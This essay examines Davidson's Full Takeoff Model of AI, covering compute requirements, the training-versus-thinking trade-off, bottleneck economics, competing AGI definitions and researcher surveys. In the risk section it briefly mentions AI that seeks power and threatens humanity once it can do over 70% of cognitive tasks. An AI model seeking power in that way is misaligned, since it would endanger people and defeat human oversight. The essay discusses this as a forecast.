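Unlike AGI, 100%-AI also requires enough copies of the AI to replace everyone who does the tasks now. In Davidson's example, people around the world write a billion emails a day, and AI can write them equally well but has only enough runtime compute for a million. AI can then readily perform the task but not automate it. To automate it, AI has to write slightly more than a billion a day, at which point people are better off doing something else. If they all turn to programming, the world produces more code than before, so replacing people at programming would take more copies of the AI.

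Davidson's best guesses implied that the world could run about 10 trillion AGIs by the time it had trained the first. A simple calculation gives the same order of magnitude. A training run of 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP that takes 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about four months, needs chips capable of 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP per second. If one AGI runs on 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second, the same chips can then run 10<sup>13</sup>, or 10 trillion, copies. Epoch AI puts the world's labour force at 3.6 billion, so there would be almost 3,000 AGIs for every worker. Elsewhere Davidson used 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second for an AGI, which would still give nearly 300 per worker.

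The result depends on AGI taking a very large amount of compute to train. If training took only 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, the same calculation would give 100,000 copies. The world would then have AGI by this definition, but nearly everyone would still be needed at work until there were many more chips.

### Longer thinking in place of larger training runs

Spare runtime compute could also make AI more capable. Models often do better when they think for longer, so Davidson suggested that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needed for AGI might match AGI if it had 100 times as much thinking time.

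In one of his examples, developers train a model with 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP, a hundredth of the AGI requirement, and have enough chips to run 100 billion AGIs. He supposed they might get as much work from the weaker model as from a billion AGIs. His other figure, that every tenfold cut in training requires 100 times as much thinking, is less optimistic. At that rate, a hundredfold cut requires 10,000 times as much thinking, and the chips do the work of 10 million AGIs. That is still hundreds of times the number of people he thought were working on software for the most advanced AI.

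Davidson estimated that this trade could reduce the training run needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000, or possibly more. Including it made his best-guess date about five years earlier. The draft model left the trade out, and the reviewer wanted it included, with the reduction capped at a factor of about 1,000. The reviewer was right, because developers have since released models that think at length before answering.

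When the model includes the trade between training and thinking time, full automation can come before AGI, because Davidson defined the AGI training requirement without extra thinking time. The trade also makes the profit condition in "readily" more important, because an AI that needs 10,000 times as much computation to do a task may be able to do it only at a price nobody would pay.

### What the model predicted in 2023

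Davidson's first, rough estimate was that takeoff would last around eight years, the time needed to cross a gap of 10<sup>4</sup> at about a factor of three a year. The Full Takeoff Model includes more obstacles to investment, which lengthened the estimate to about 12 years, but accounting for AI's help with research and output then cut it to about five.

Because most of the inputs were guesses, Davidson and Epoch AI ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. They also repeated this with a much lower median requirement for AGI.

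| Percentile | Full automation possible, AGI at about 10<sup>36</sup> | Length of takeoff | Full automation possible, AGI at about 10<sup>31</sup> | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2029 | 0.8 years | 2027 | 0.5 years |
| 50% | 2043 | 2.9 years | 2033 | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 2070 | 7.6 years | 2044 | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 2100 or later | 12.5 years | 2054 | 6.1 years |

The median date of 2043 was ten years earlier than the one from Cotra's framework with the same training requirements. Davidson's personal median for takeoff was also three years, but he gave very fast and very slow takeoffs higher probabilities than the model's. He put a 10% chance on takeoff lasting less than about four months, mostly because AI might improve in a sudden jump, and a 10% chance on it lasting more than 20 years.

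The *Takeoff speeds report* also compares the results with a definition from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a full four years before the first one-year doubling begins. This happened in 74% of the runs with the higher AGI requirement and 49% of those with the lower one. A takeoff that lasts three years when measured by AI ability can therefore still be slow by Christiano's definition.

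Davidson redrew the inputs whenever they implied that AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy's tasks or 5% of research tasks. This was reasonable in 2023, but it removed many combinations with a wide gap and lowered the median gap from 10<sup>4</sup> to about 10<sup>3.3</sup>. Rerunning the model now would require new limits.

### GATE, a later model of the same kind

In 2025 Epoch AI published GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), a model with a similar loop in which AI raises output and the output pays for more AI. GATE relates compute to the share of tasks AI can automate more simply than Davidson's model does. More compute has no effect on the share until it passes a threshold, after which the share rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, reaching 100% at 10<sup>36.5</sup> FLOP.

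Users set the gap as a fraction of the orders of magnitude of compute between the largest training run at the start of 2025 and full automation. That distance is about 10.8 orders of magnitude, and the default fraction is 55%, which gives a gap of about six. The documentation's formula measures this gap from 20% of tasks, as Davidson did, but its text measures it from the threshold. If the formula is right, each tenfold increase in compute adds about 13 percentage points to the share of tasks AI can perform. On Davidson's curve, a tenfold increase adds about 9 points at the bottom and 22 at the top.

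GATE avoids the odd result in Davidson's code. If a user of GATE makes full automation 1,000 times harder and leaves the fraction at 55%, the start of the gap becomes harder too, by a factor of about 20. This is still an assumption, but a more natural one, because a forecaster who has underestimated the hardest tasks may have underestimated the others as well.

The two models also treat investment differently. GATE has no special threshold for investment at 6% of tasks. By default, its investors know from the start that AI will eventually automate everything, and they choose the spending that is best for a typical household over time. Users can make investors less certain, which slows investment. GATE also by default lets extra thinking make up for a training run about 300 times too small, at the same rate of 100 times the thinking for each tenfold cut in training.

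GATE does not independently support Davidson's numbers, because its requirement for full automation also comes from Cotra, and Epoch AI cited Davidson's report as one source for the size of the gap. The two requirements are also not quite comparable, because GATE's tasks include physical work and it measures effective compute against the software of 2025 instead of 2020. Epoch AI says GATE's results are not its own forecasts and are more useful for general patterns than for exact figures.

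### How the forecast has fared

As of December 2026, AI could not readily automate all cognitive tasks. This rules out only the fastest simulations, because full automation arrived by late 2025 in 1% of simulations with the higher AGI requirement, and by the start of 2027 in 10% of those with the lower requirement. It is too early to test either median date.

The inputs are more informative. GATE's starting values are for the start of 2025, about two and a half years after the date of Davidson's figure for the largest training run.

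| Input | Davidson, 2023 | Epoch AI, start of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
| Time for software efficiency to double | 2.5 years | 16 months |
| Yearly investment | tens of billions of dollars, including research | about $200 billion on computing alone |

The compute used in training runs grew about threefold a year over this period. With software improving by 70% a year, effective compute grew about fivefold a year. Davidson expected that pace only after the surge in investment that would come once AI could readily automate 6% of tasks. It is more likely that investors acted before AI reached that threshold than that AI had already reached it, since investors can pay for what they expect AI to do later, as they do in GATE. Davidson had also said that AGI would arrive two to five years earlier if software improved faster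 than he assumed.

The bottom of Davidson's curve now looks wrong as well. If software efficiency doubled every 16 months from 2020, the largest training run at the start of 2025 was equivalent to about 7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Fivefold growth each year for two more years would bring that to nearly 2 × 10<sup>28</sup>. On his best-guess curve, AI cannot take over any new tasks until 10<sup>30</sup>. Yet AI agents have built an operating system for under $1,000, and AI does much of the routine coding. Unless almost none of this work meets the "readily" condition, the curve starts at too high a level of compute.

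Davidson's curve can be corrected in two ways, which lead to very different dates. If only the easy tasks need less compute than he assumed, the curve should start lower but still end at 10<sup>36</sup>. Davidson thought the distance from 1% to 20% of tasks was as large as the gap from 20% to 100%, which would put the 1% mark at 10<sup>28</sup>, close to the projected size of the largest training run in late 2026. In the critic's test, this correction made AGI arrive only about two years earlier. If the hardest tasks also need much less compute, the whole curve should move down. With a median requirement of 10<sup>31</sup>, the model's median date was 2033, ten years earlier than with 10<sup>36</sup>. Success on easier tasks cannot show which correction is right, because the two differ in how much compute they assume for tasks AI still cannot do.

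## How much depends on "nearly all" rather than "all"

The tasks AI still cannot do may matter far more than their share of all tasks suggests. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* describes an imaginary economy with two sectors, writing think-pieces and constructing buildings, in which AI speeds up only the writing. Half the population works in each sector, and people want exactly one think-piece per building. When AI takes over the writing, the writers can move to construction, which doubles output. After that, output cannot rise further however fast AI writes, because each extra think-piece would need another building.

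Real economies are more flexible, because people usually accept a little less of one thing in return for much more of another. The CES production function in Davidson's model represents this flexibility with the parameter ρ. The function also gives the minimum and maximum that automating a given share of tasks could add to output.

### The least and the most that AI could add

Take a large number of equally important tasks, all of which people do at first, and measure each task's output on a scale where it starts at 1. Total output, which also starts at 1, is then

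output = (average of (task output)<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

When ρ is below zero, raising a small task output to the power ρ gives a large number, so the tasks with the least output dominate the average, and a task with very large output contributes almost nothing to it.

The lower limit is a factor of 1/(1 − *x*), from Davidson's simpler example. In it, AI takes over a share *x* of the tasks, and the people who did them move to the remaining tasks. They raise the output of each remaining task to 1/(1 − *x*) times its earlier level, and AI only matches that increase on the tasks it has taken over.

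For the upper limit, let AI's output grow without end. The AI tasks then drop out of the average, which leaves only the human ones:

output = ((1 − *x*) × (1/(1 − *x*))<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup> = (1/(1 − *x*))<sup>1 − 1/ρ</sup>

Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. If ρ is −2, doing more of one task compensates less for a shortage of another, and the exponent is 1.5.

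| Share of tasks automated | Output rises at least | At most, if ρ = −0.5 | At most, if ρ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times | 2.8 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1,000 times | 32 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 1,000,000 times | 1,000 times |
| 100% | depends on how many AIs run | no finite limit | no finite limit |

Halving the share of tasks left to people, however small it already is, doubles the lower limit and, at Davidson's ρ, multiplies the upper limit by eight. Automating 99% of tasks rather than 98% therefore multiplies output by as much as automating 50% rather than none.

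The lower limit assumes that AI does only as much of each task as people now do of theirs. The upper limit assumes unlimited AI, which would require unlimited chips. Both assume that everyone whose work AI takes over moves to another task at once and is as good at it as the people already doing it. Few translators who became surgeons would be as good as existing surgeons. If nobody moved, the exponent for the upper limit would be 2 instead of 3, and the upper limit at 99% would be 10,000 instead of a million.

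The ceilings exist only because ρ is below zero. At zero or above, enough of one task can make up for a shortage of any other, so unlimited AI on even a few tasks would make output unlimited. The difference between "nearly all" and "all" would then hardly matter.

### How tightly the last tasks bind

Economists usually state the same property as an elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). Davidson's ρ of −0.5 is a σ of about 0.67. Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3, which is a ρ of about −2.3. They call tasks "weak links" because the scarcest ones limit total output.

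Jones and Tonetti base this value on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour. These estimates averaged 0.3 in one literature review, and more recent ones range from about 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat them as upper limits for σ, because firms can also respond to prices by automating more tasks, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks are. They also cite the share of American business income that goes to computers, which fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though a chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen.

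This is decent evidence that σ is below one, but weaker evidence about an economy with a million times more of some tasks than of others. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* makes a similar point about remote work. Barnett had used a very high elasticity of substitution between remote and non-remote tasks, so in his model more remote work alone could raise output enormously. The comment replies that an elasticity estimated for today's economy cannot show whether a bottleneck exists. The same doubt applies to Jones and Tonetti's low value.

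At that value, even infinitely productive AI would raise GDP surprisingly little. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, and if AI did all of that work with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by less than 1%. If AI did the same for all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of GDP, GDP would rise by less than a fifth.

These gains are small partly because the calculation keeps workers on their current tasks. The effect is clearest in Jones and Tonetti's example of an economy where AI becomes infinitely good at 95% of tasks and people keep the other 5%. Their formula gives a 3.6-fold rise in output. The table compares this with the results for Davidson's ρ and for workers who change tasks.

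| Output when AI does 95% of tasks without limit | Workers stay where they are | Workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | 3.6 times | 72 times |
| σ = 0.67 (Davidson) | 400 times | 8,000 times |

The choice of σ changes the answer by a factor of about 110, and the movement of workers changes it by a factor of 20. Any claim about how much the last 5% matters therefore depends heavily on both, and nobody has observed either for automation on this scale.

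The economics behind both models comes from a 2019 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, which the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* lists among its sources. In their account, automation increases each worker's contribution to output by concentrating the same workers on fewer tasks, but reduces each machine's contribution by spreading the same machines over more tasks. Jones and Tonetti summarise the paper as showing that bottlenecks may hold growth back, but that growth can still explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. When workers are equally productive at every task, the gain from concentrating them equals Davidson's upper limit.

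### The ceiling that machines set

A millionfold rise in output is implausible in the short run, because building houses, for example, takes bricks and cranes as well as thought. The Full Takeoff Model therefore assigns a fixed fraction of tasks to physical capital, and neither people nor AI can do those tasks. Even unlimited AGI can then raise output only to a certain level until the economy has more machines or better technology.

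Davidson's summary puts this ceiling at about six times for world output and about 100 times for hardware research, and calls both numbers a wild guess. The *Takeoff speeds report* puts the ceiling for output at about four. A short calculation gives the lower figure. If machines account for half of output and unlimited AI does everything else, the CES function gives

ceiling = (1/0.5)<sup>−1/ρ</sup>

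which is 2<sup>2</sup> = 4 at a ρ of −0.5. A ceiling of six requires a ρ of about −0.39, so the two figures are closer than they look. In hardware research, machines account for only 30% of costs, and a ceiling of 100 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.26. Research may well be the more flexible of the two. A billion brilliant engineers could get much more out of each experiment, but they could not house anyone without more buildings.

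The same function shows how much automating the last cognitive tasks adds under these ceilings. The figures below are for a case with unlimited AI, a fixed stock of machines, and people who move to whatever cognitive tasks remain.

| Share of cognitive tasks automated | World output (ceiling of 4) | Hardware research (ceiling of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.2 times | 7 times |
| 90% | 3.8 times | 63 times |
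| 99% | 4.0 times | 97 times |
| 100% | 4 times | 100 times |

Automating the last tenth of cognitive tasks adds only about 6% to output, because by then machines limit output more than cognitive work does. In hardware research it adds almost 60%. So the last few per cent of tasks matter little to GDP at first, but a good deal more to the research that drives Davidson's forecast. Software research has a similar constraint, since researchers need computing power for their experiments.

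The ceiling also rises as the economy builds more machines. Once abundant AI does all the cognitive work, doubling the machines doubles output, and part of that output pays for more machines. According to Coefficient Giving's *Catchup growth technical note*, this feedback makes a large takeoff possible in principle. The size of the takeoff also depends on how much people invest, how fast machines wear out, and whether land, energy or materials run short.

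Some values from Jones and Tonetti's model give a rough example. Machines start out worth 2.5 times yearly output, people invest a fifth of output, and 5% of machines wear out each year. If AI has raised output fourfold, investment is 0.8 times the old yearly output, of which 0.125 replaces worn-out machines. The stock of machines then grows by 27% a year, and so does output. *The AI industrial explosion, part 2* likewise argues that the transition can be fast if machines can quickly produce more machines.

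With AI at 90% of cognitive tasks, this growth would start almost as fast, at about 25% a year. But the tasks left to humans would become scarcer relative to everything else as machines accumulated. Even with unlimited machines and AI, output could not exceed about 4,000 times its starting level at Davidson's ρ, or 36 times at Jones and Tonetti's. These tasks therefore matter little while machines are scarce and much more later, though at Davidson's ρ that may be too far off to affect any forecast people could act on.

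### Would AI stay stuck at 90%?

A ceiling on output matters only if AI remains unable to do the remaining tasks for a long time. Jones and Tonetti test this by simulating three futures. In one, humans keep 3% of tasks for ever. In another, machines eventually take over every task. In the third, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it.

Jones and Tonetti simulate each future with two rates of machine improvement. If machines improve as they have across American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than under constant growth. At this rate, the three futures look the same for about 75 years. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.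 If some do, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year.

History gives some support to their emphasis on automating new tasks. They estimate that if American firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, but had kept improving the machines they already used, at least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. The estimate relies on ChatGPT's judgement of which tasks firms had automated by each date. At a σ of 0.1, the loss is 57%.

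Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces much of the disagreement about growth to these weak links. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor discusses the fast scenario, in which growth reaches 13% by 2040, but expects at least 30% by then because automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine.

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model builds in a similar view, so replacing "all" with "nearly all" barely changes its date for AGI. Davidson expected AI that could do most tasks to attract enormous investment and speed up AI research, so that developers could soon train systems for the remaining tasks. Researchers would also have strong reasons to work on whichever task was holding up the others. On his best-guess curve, going from 90% to 100% of tasks takes about 2.9 times as much effective compute. That would take about 14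 months if effective compute grew 2.5-fold a year, or eight months if it grew fivefold. Going from 99% to 100% would take about six weeks at the slower rate.

In Davidson's simulations, much of the acceleration in economic growth also comes before AI can perform every task. In the median results, world output was doubling every 8.4 years at five years before full automation, and every 0.7 years at one year before. Davidson thought these rates were too fast because the model ignores delays in putting AI to use.

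However, the final stretch is short because the curve rises in a straight line between 50% and 100% on a logarithmic scale. The *Takeoff speeds report* lists the possibility of "a tail of tasks" among the appendices still to be written. If there is such a tail, the last 1% could be much harder than the 1% before it. If it took 1,000 times as much effective compute, that would add about seven and a half years at 2.5-fold growth a year, or a little over four years at fivefold growth. AI would already meet the "nearly all" standard during that time.

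Davidson's argument is convincing for tasks that need only more skill, since AI has often acquired skills quickly once developers concentrated on them. It is weaker for tasks that are slow for other reasons. For example, learning whether a treatment prevents dementia requires following patients for years, even with a billion AIs on the research team.

AI can also become dangerous before it can do everything. Davidson guessed that AI would need to be able to do more than 70% of cognitive tasks to threaten humanity's survival by seeking power. Jones argues that weak links may bring risks forward while they delay benefits, because damaging a single link can do great harm. An AI that is superhuman only at software could still help someone hack the financial system. Preparations for such harms would start too late if they began only once AI could do "nearly all" tasks.

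### Tasks that people may keep

Some tasks may stay with people however capable AI becomes. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing work such as professional sport, teaching kindergarten, closing sensitive business deals, rewiring old buildings and sitting up at night with confused dementia patients for decades.

The reasons differ. Rewiring requires manual work, and Davidson's definition counts only the thinking involved. A business deal may just be difficult. Sports audiences want to watch people. Computers have played chess better than the best humans for decades, but people still follow human tournaments.

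Laws can also reserve work for people, for instance by requiring a human judge to pass sentence. The definition doesn't need an exception for such tasks, because Davidson treated regulation as a limit on AI's impact, not on its capabilities.

Customers' preferences are harder to deal with, because the human may be part of what they are buying. The economists Trammell and Korinek define AGI as the ability to perform "all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans". AI met that standard for playing chess long ago, but it can never be a person who plays chess. If being that person counts as a task, a literal "all" would put AGI out of reach for a reason unrelated to intelligence.

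The sensible solution is to leave tasks of this kind out of both the total and the share that AI can perform. If they made up 3% of total pay and AI could do work worth 95%, AI would cover 95 of the remaining 97 points, or about 98%. However, this exception should cover only tasks for which people would still prefer a human if AI did the work equally well. Many patients now say they want a human doctor, but some may only want a good one and would change their minds if AI gave better care.

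A forecast of output has to treat the two kinds of reserved task differently. Tasks that customers want people to do probably limit output less than the CES function implies. With ρ below zero, the function makes every task essential, so output would fall to zero if any one stopped. That is plausible for generating electricity but not for professional football. Tasks that the law reserves for people can limit output much more, because other work often has to wait for them. If a human official must read every application for a new medicine, patients will get only as many new medicines as officials have time to approve, even if AI designs thousands a year.

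## How other definitions of AGI change the forecast

In Davidson's model, replacing "nearly all" with "all" usually moves the date of AGI by months. Other definitions differ from his in several clauses, and forecasts based on them can be decades apart.

The best-known alternative is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, reviews nine earlier definitions and proposes a scale instead of a single threshold. Emerging AGI is about as good as an unskilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Competent AGI does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the median skilled adult. Expert and Exceptional AGI reach the 90th and 99th percentiles, and superintelligence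 outperforms everyone. From Competent upwards, the AI is compared only with people who have the relevant skill, so its written English, for example, is compared with that of fluent writers.

Davidson took his training requirements from Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors report. The report forecasts transformative AI, which would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra's estimates are for a single program that could do enough intellectual work, well enough, to drive such a change by itself.

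Economists who model growth often go further than Davidson. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh define AGI as the ability of AI systems to perform all tasks humans can perform. Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) assumes that computing power can do all economically valuable work.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is one of a series of surveys about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. METR's short guide *AGI* uses the term for AI that automates "the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level", including projects that take months.

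| Definition | Tasks covered | Standard | One system or several | Cost | Must people be using it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | nearly all cognitive tasks | a human professional | either | profitable to use | no |
| OpenAI charter | most economically valuable work | better than humans | "systems" | not stated | unclear |
| Morris and colleagues, Competent level | most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills | median skilled adult | one | not stated | no |
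| Cotra | enough intellectual work to transform the world | as good as that change requires | one | someone can afford the training | no |
| Korinek and Suh | all human tasks | able to perform them | "systems" | not stated | no |
| Restrepo | all economically valuable work | able to perform it | not stated | any finite amount of computing | no |
| AI Impacts | every task | better than human workers | "machines" | cheaper than people | no |
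| METR | vast majority of non-physical work | expert | not stated | not stated | unclear |

The tests described in an earlier section, from Metaculus and from Hendrycks and colleagues, require a single system and leave out cost.

### Which wording brings the date forward

OpenAI's threshold, "most economically valuable work", is lower than nearly all cognitive tasks, and Davidson's curve gives a rough idea of how much lower. On his best guess, AI that can readily perform half of cognitive tasks needs about a 190th of the effective compute that AGI needs. OpenAI's threshold would therefore come almost six years before Davidson's if effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, or a little over three years before if it grows fivefold.

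That calculation ignores physical work, which is also economically valuable. If thinking accounts for 73% of US wages, as assumed earlier, an AI without a robot body would need to do 68% of cognitive tasks to do half of all work. The lead then shrinks to between two and three and a half years. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include physical work, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021.

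Older ideas of AGI usually included physical tasks. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that could read Shakespeare and grease a car. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, said in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that common definitions dropped the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. Excluding physical tasks moves the forecast earlier even if AI progress is unchanged.

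OpenAI's charter requires more skill than Davidson's definition, because AI has to outperform people rather than match them. How much more depends on which people it has to outperform. Morris and colleagues place the charter's threshold near their Exceptional level, the 99th percentile of skilled adults. That seems too high, because an employer who wants to replace an ordinary accountant doesn't need one of the best accountants in the country. But if they are right, AI could reach OpenAI's threshold after Davidson's, even though OpenAI's covers fewer tasks.

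OpenAI's charter also requires autonomy. Davidson's definition doesn't need a separate clause for this, because choosing what to do next and checking the result are cognitive tasks, and AI that can do nearly all cognitive tasks can run without much supervision. The charter's threshold is only "most" work, so its autonomy clause excludes some systems that would otherwise qualify. For example, an AI that did 60% of the world's work by value but needed a person to start and check every piece of it would not meet OpenAI's definition.

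The definitions also differ in how they treat AI that is expensive to run. Suppose an AI could draft a contract as well as a lawyer but used $50,000 of computing power each time. In Restrepo's model, this would count as a task AI can do, even though people would keep doing it. Davidson would not count it until the price fell far enough for a firm to profit from using the AI. The AI Impacts surveys have the strictest cost standard, because machines must be cheaper than people at every task, including poorly paid work.

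### Growth targets and levels

Some definitions do not mention tasks. METR cites the view of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that true AGI means economic growth of 10% a year. Anyone can check this target against published statistics, unlike Davidson's percentage. But reaching it depends on adoption, which regulation could delay until long after AI is able to do the work.

A growth target can also be met before AGI. In the median results of Davidson's simulations, world output was already growing by about 8.6% a year five years before full automation, and far faster a year before it. Growth would therefore have passed 10% more than four years before full automation. His model has no delays in adoption, so this is an extreme case, but it shows that converting a growth forecast into an AGI forecast requires an assumption about how quickly people will adopt AI.

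Cotra's definition mostly avoids the problem because it concerns what a program could bring about. Davidson's median date is ten years earlier than Cotra's, but he attributed this to larger spending on training, AI's help with research, and the use of spare computing power to make up for smaller training runs. The gap is therefore weak evidence about how a definition's wording affects the forecast.

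A scale of levels has no single arrival date, so a forecaster has to choose a level. Morris and colleagues suggest that Competent AGI is the closest match to most earlier definitions. In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT and its competitors as Emerging AGI, with competent performance on some tasks, such as short essays and simple code. Like Davidson, they wanted to measure what AI could do in principle, because requiring deployment would bring in legal and social obstacles unrelated to the technology.

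The levels combine skill and breadth in a way Davidson's percentage does not. An AI that performs at the 90th percentile on 60% of cognitive tasks and is useless at the rest could qualify as Expert AGI, because the levels require a standard on "most" tasks. Davidson would score it at about 60% and consider it well short of AGI. Scientific American points out that the proposal doesn't specify which tasks to test, or how many tasks a system must perform to count as general rather than narrow. Two people could therefore agree on everything a model can do and still put it on different levels.

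In a 2024 interview quoted by Scientific American, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, and that he and the interviewer would probably disagree about even the year it arrived. People may well experience AGI that way, but a forecast needs an event that either has or has not happened by a given date.

### Every task or every occupation

The surveys by AI Impacts provide the clearest evidence that wording alone can change a forecast. Since 2016 the organisation has asked researchers who publish at leading AI venues when they expect AI to match people. It asks some when machines will be able to do every task, and others when machines will be able to do every occupation. It assigns the questions at random, so the two groups should hold similar views about AI.

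AI Impacts ran the latest round of its researcher survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six venues in 2023. About 10% replied. After removing people invited by mistake, the organisers analysed the remaining 1,580. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2042, and a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation by 2098.

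*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AGI forecasts, gives the dates for occupations from the two previous rounds.

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap between the forecasts for automating every task and automating every occupation has almost halved, but it is still 56 years. Measured from the survey date, the forecast is 18 years for every task and 74 years for every occupation.

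The survey's wording doesn't support the review's explanation that the later date for full automation of labour reflects the need for economic adoption as well as capability. Respondents estimate when occupations will become fully automatable. In the 2023 questionnaire, both groups were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

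Read literally, the answers are also in the wrong order. The date for occupations should be the same as the date for tasks, or earlier. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. This includes the work of coordinating tasks. A nurse has to decide what to do first and carry information from one patient to the next, but those are also tasks, so they don't make the job more than the sum of its tasks.

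The two sets of questions also differed in other ways in 2023. Only the group asked about tasks had to assume that scientific work would continue without major disruption, which should make their dates somewhat earlier. Ruling out a war or a ban on research might explain a few years of the 56-year gap, but hardly all of it. The order of the questions seems a more promising explanation, because the group asked about occupations first estimated dates for particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, before considering all occupations. A respondent who has just imagined a robot surgeon has a hard case in mind, while "every task" may suggest short, well-defined problems like those in AI benchmarks.

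According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey are unsure why the gap is so large and think differences in definitions and wording may account for part of it. The evidence favours a framing effect as the main cause, because real differences between tasks and occupations could only explain a gap in the opposite direction. Economists' estimates of automation risk do show that opposite pattern, and are often lower when based on tasks than when based on occupations. However, the economists worked from lists of actual tasks, while the survey's respondents were given only the word "tasks".

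Davidson defined AGI in terms of tasks, so a forecaster who uses his definition might lean towards an earlier date than if asked about whole jobs. The forecaster could check for this by estimating when AI could readily do the thinking in a few whole jobs, such as a school head's or a ship captain's. If that date is decades later than the forecaster's date for "nearly all cognitive tasks", at least one of the estimates needs revising.

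The survey's organisers think it probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. Respondents also answered before the advances of 2025 and 2026. In October 2026, Cybernews polled 103 researchers using a much looser definition, which covers systems that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside their original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought such AI already existed, and another 24.3% expected it within two years.

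Almost half of those researchers therefore expect AGI by 2028, while the larger survey gave an even chance by 2042. The change from "every task" to "a wide range" probably explains much of the difference, but two more years of progress might too, and 103 people is a small sample. Comparing the two polls cannot isolate the effect of wording, unlike comparing the two questions within the larger survey.

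### Narrower milestones

Some forecasters now focus on the automation of AI research, which could speed up everything else. Davidson's 2023 simulations already tracked research separately, and gave a median of 4.3 years for AI to go from 20% to 100% of the tasks in hardware and software research, compared with 2.9 years for the whole economy. Research may be easier to automate, which would lengthen its period because AI would reach the 20% mark sooner. By the time AI could do 20% of the economy's tasks, it might already be doing most of the research.

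In 2025 Daniel Eth and Davidson wrote about a milestone called ASARA (AI systems for AI R&D automation), meaning AI that can fully automate AI research and development. They asked whether such systems could make software improve faster and faster with no increase in the number of chips. Davidson's earlier percentage is poorly suited to that question because the people who work on software for the most advanced AI earn only about 0.02% of the world's pay, by the estimate in an earlier section. An AI that could do all their work and nothing else would score very low on Davidson's scale, yet it might shorten the wait for AGI more than any other achievement.

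In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants described a similar path to ASARA, in which AI first speeds up researchers who still supervise it closely, then handles parts of a project alone while people set the direction, and finally runs whole cycles of research. One participant predicted that people would become the bottleneck at that last stage and that companies would try to remove them. Participants expected AI to progress from software tasks of one or two hours to research projects of 40 hours or more. By November 2026, METR's estimate for the best public models had reached 27 hours. That estimate is for software tasks with checkable answers, which are easier to hand over to AI than research.

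The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a milestone called the Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines it as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. An AI could meet this definition while people were still better at some parts of the job, provided it could do those parts well enough to keep the work going.

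This milestone is much narrower than AGI because it concerns one occupation at one company and doesn't require adding up pay across the world. It is also easier to observe, since managers at that company would have a fair idea of whether it had been reached. The group's model still covers a broad milestone, AI that is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a stricter standard of skill than Davidson's professional.

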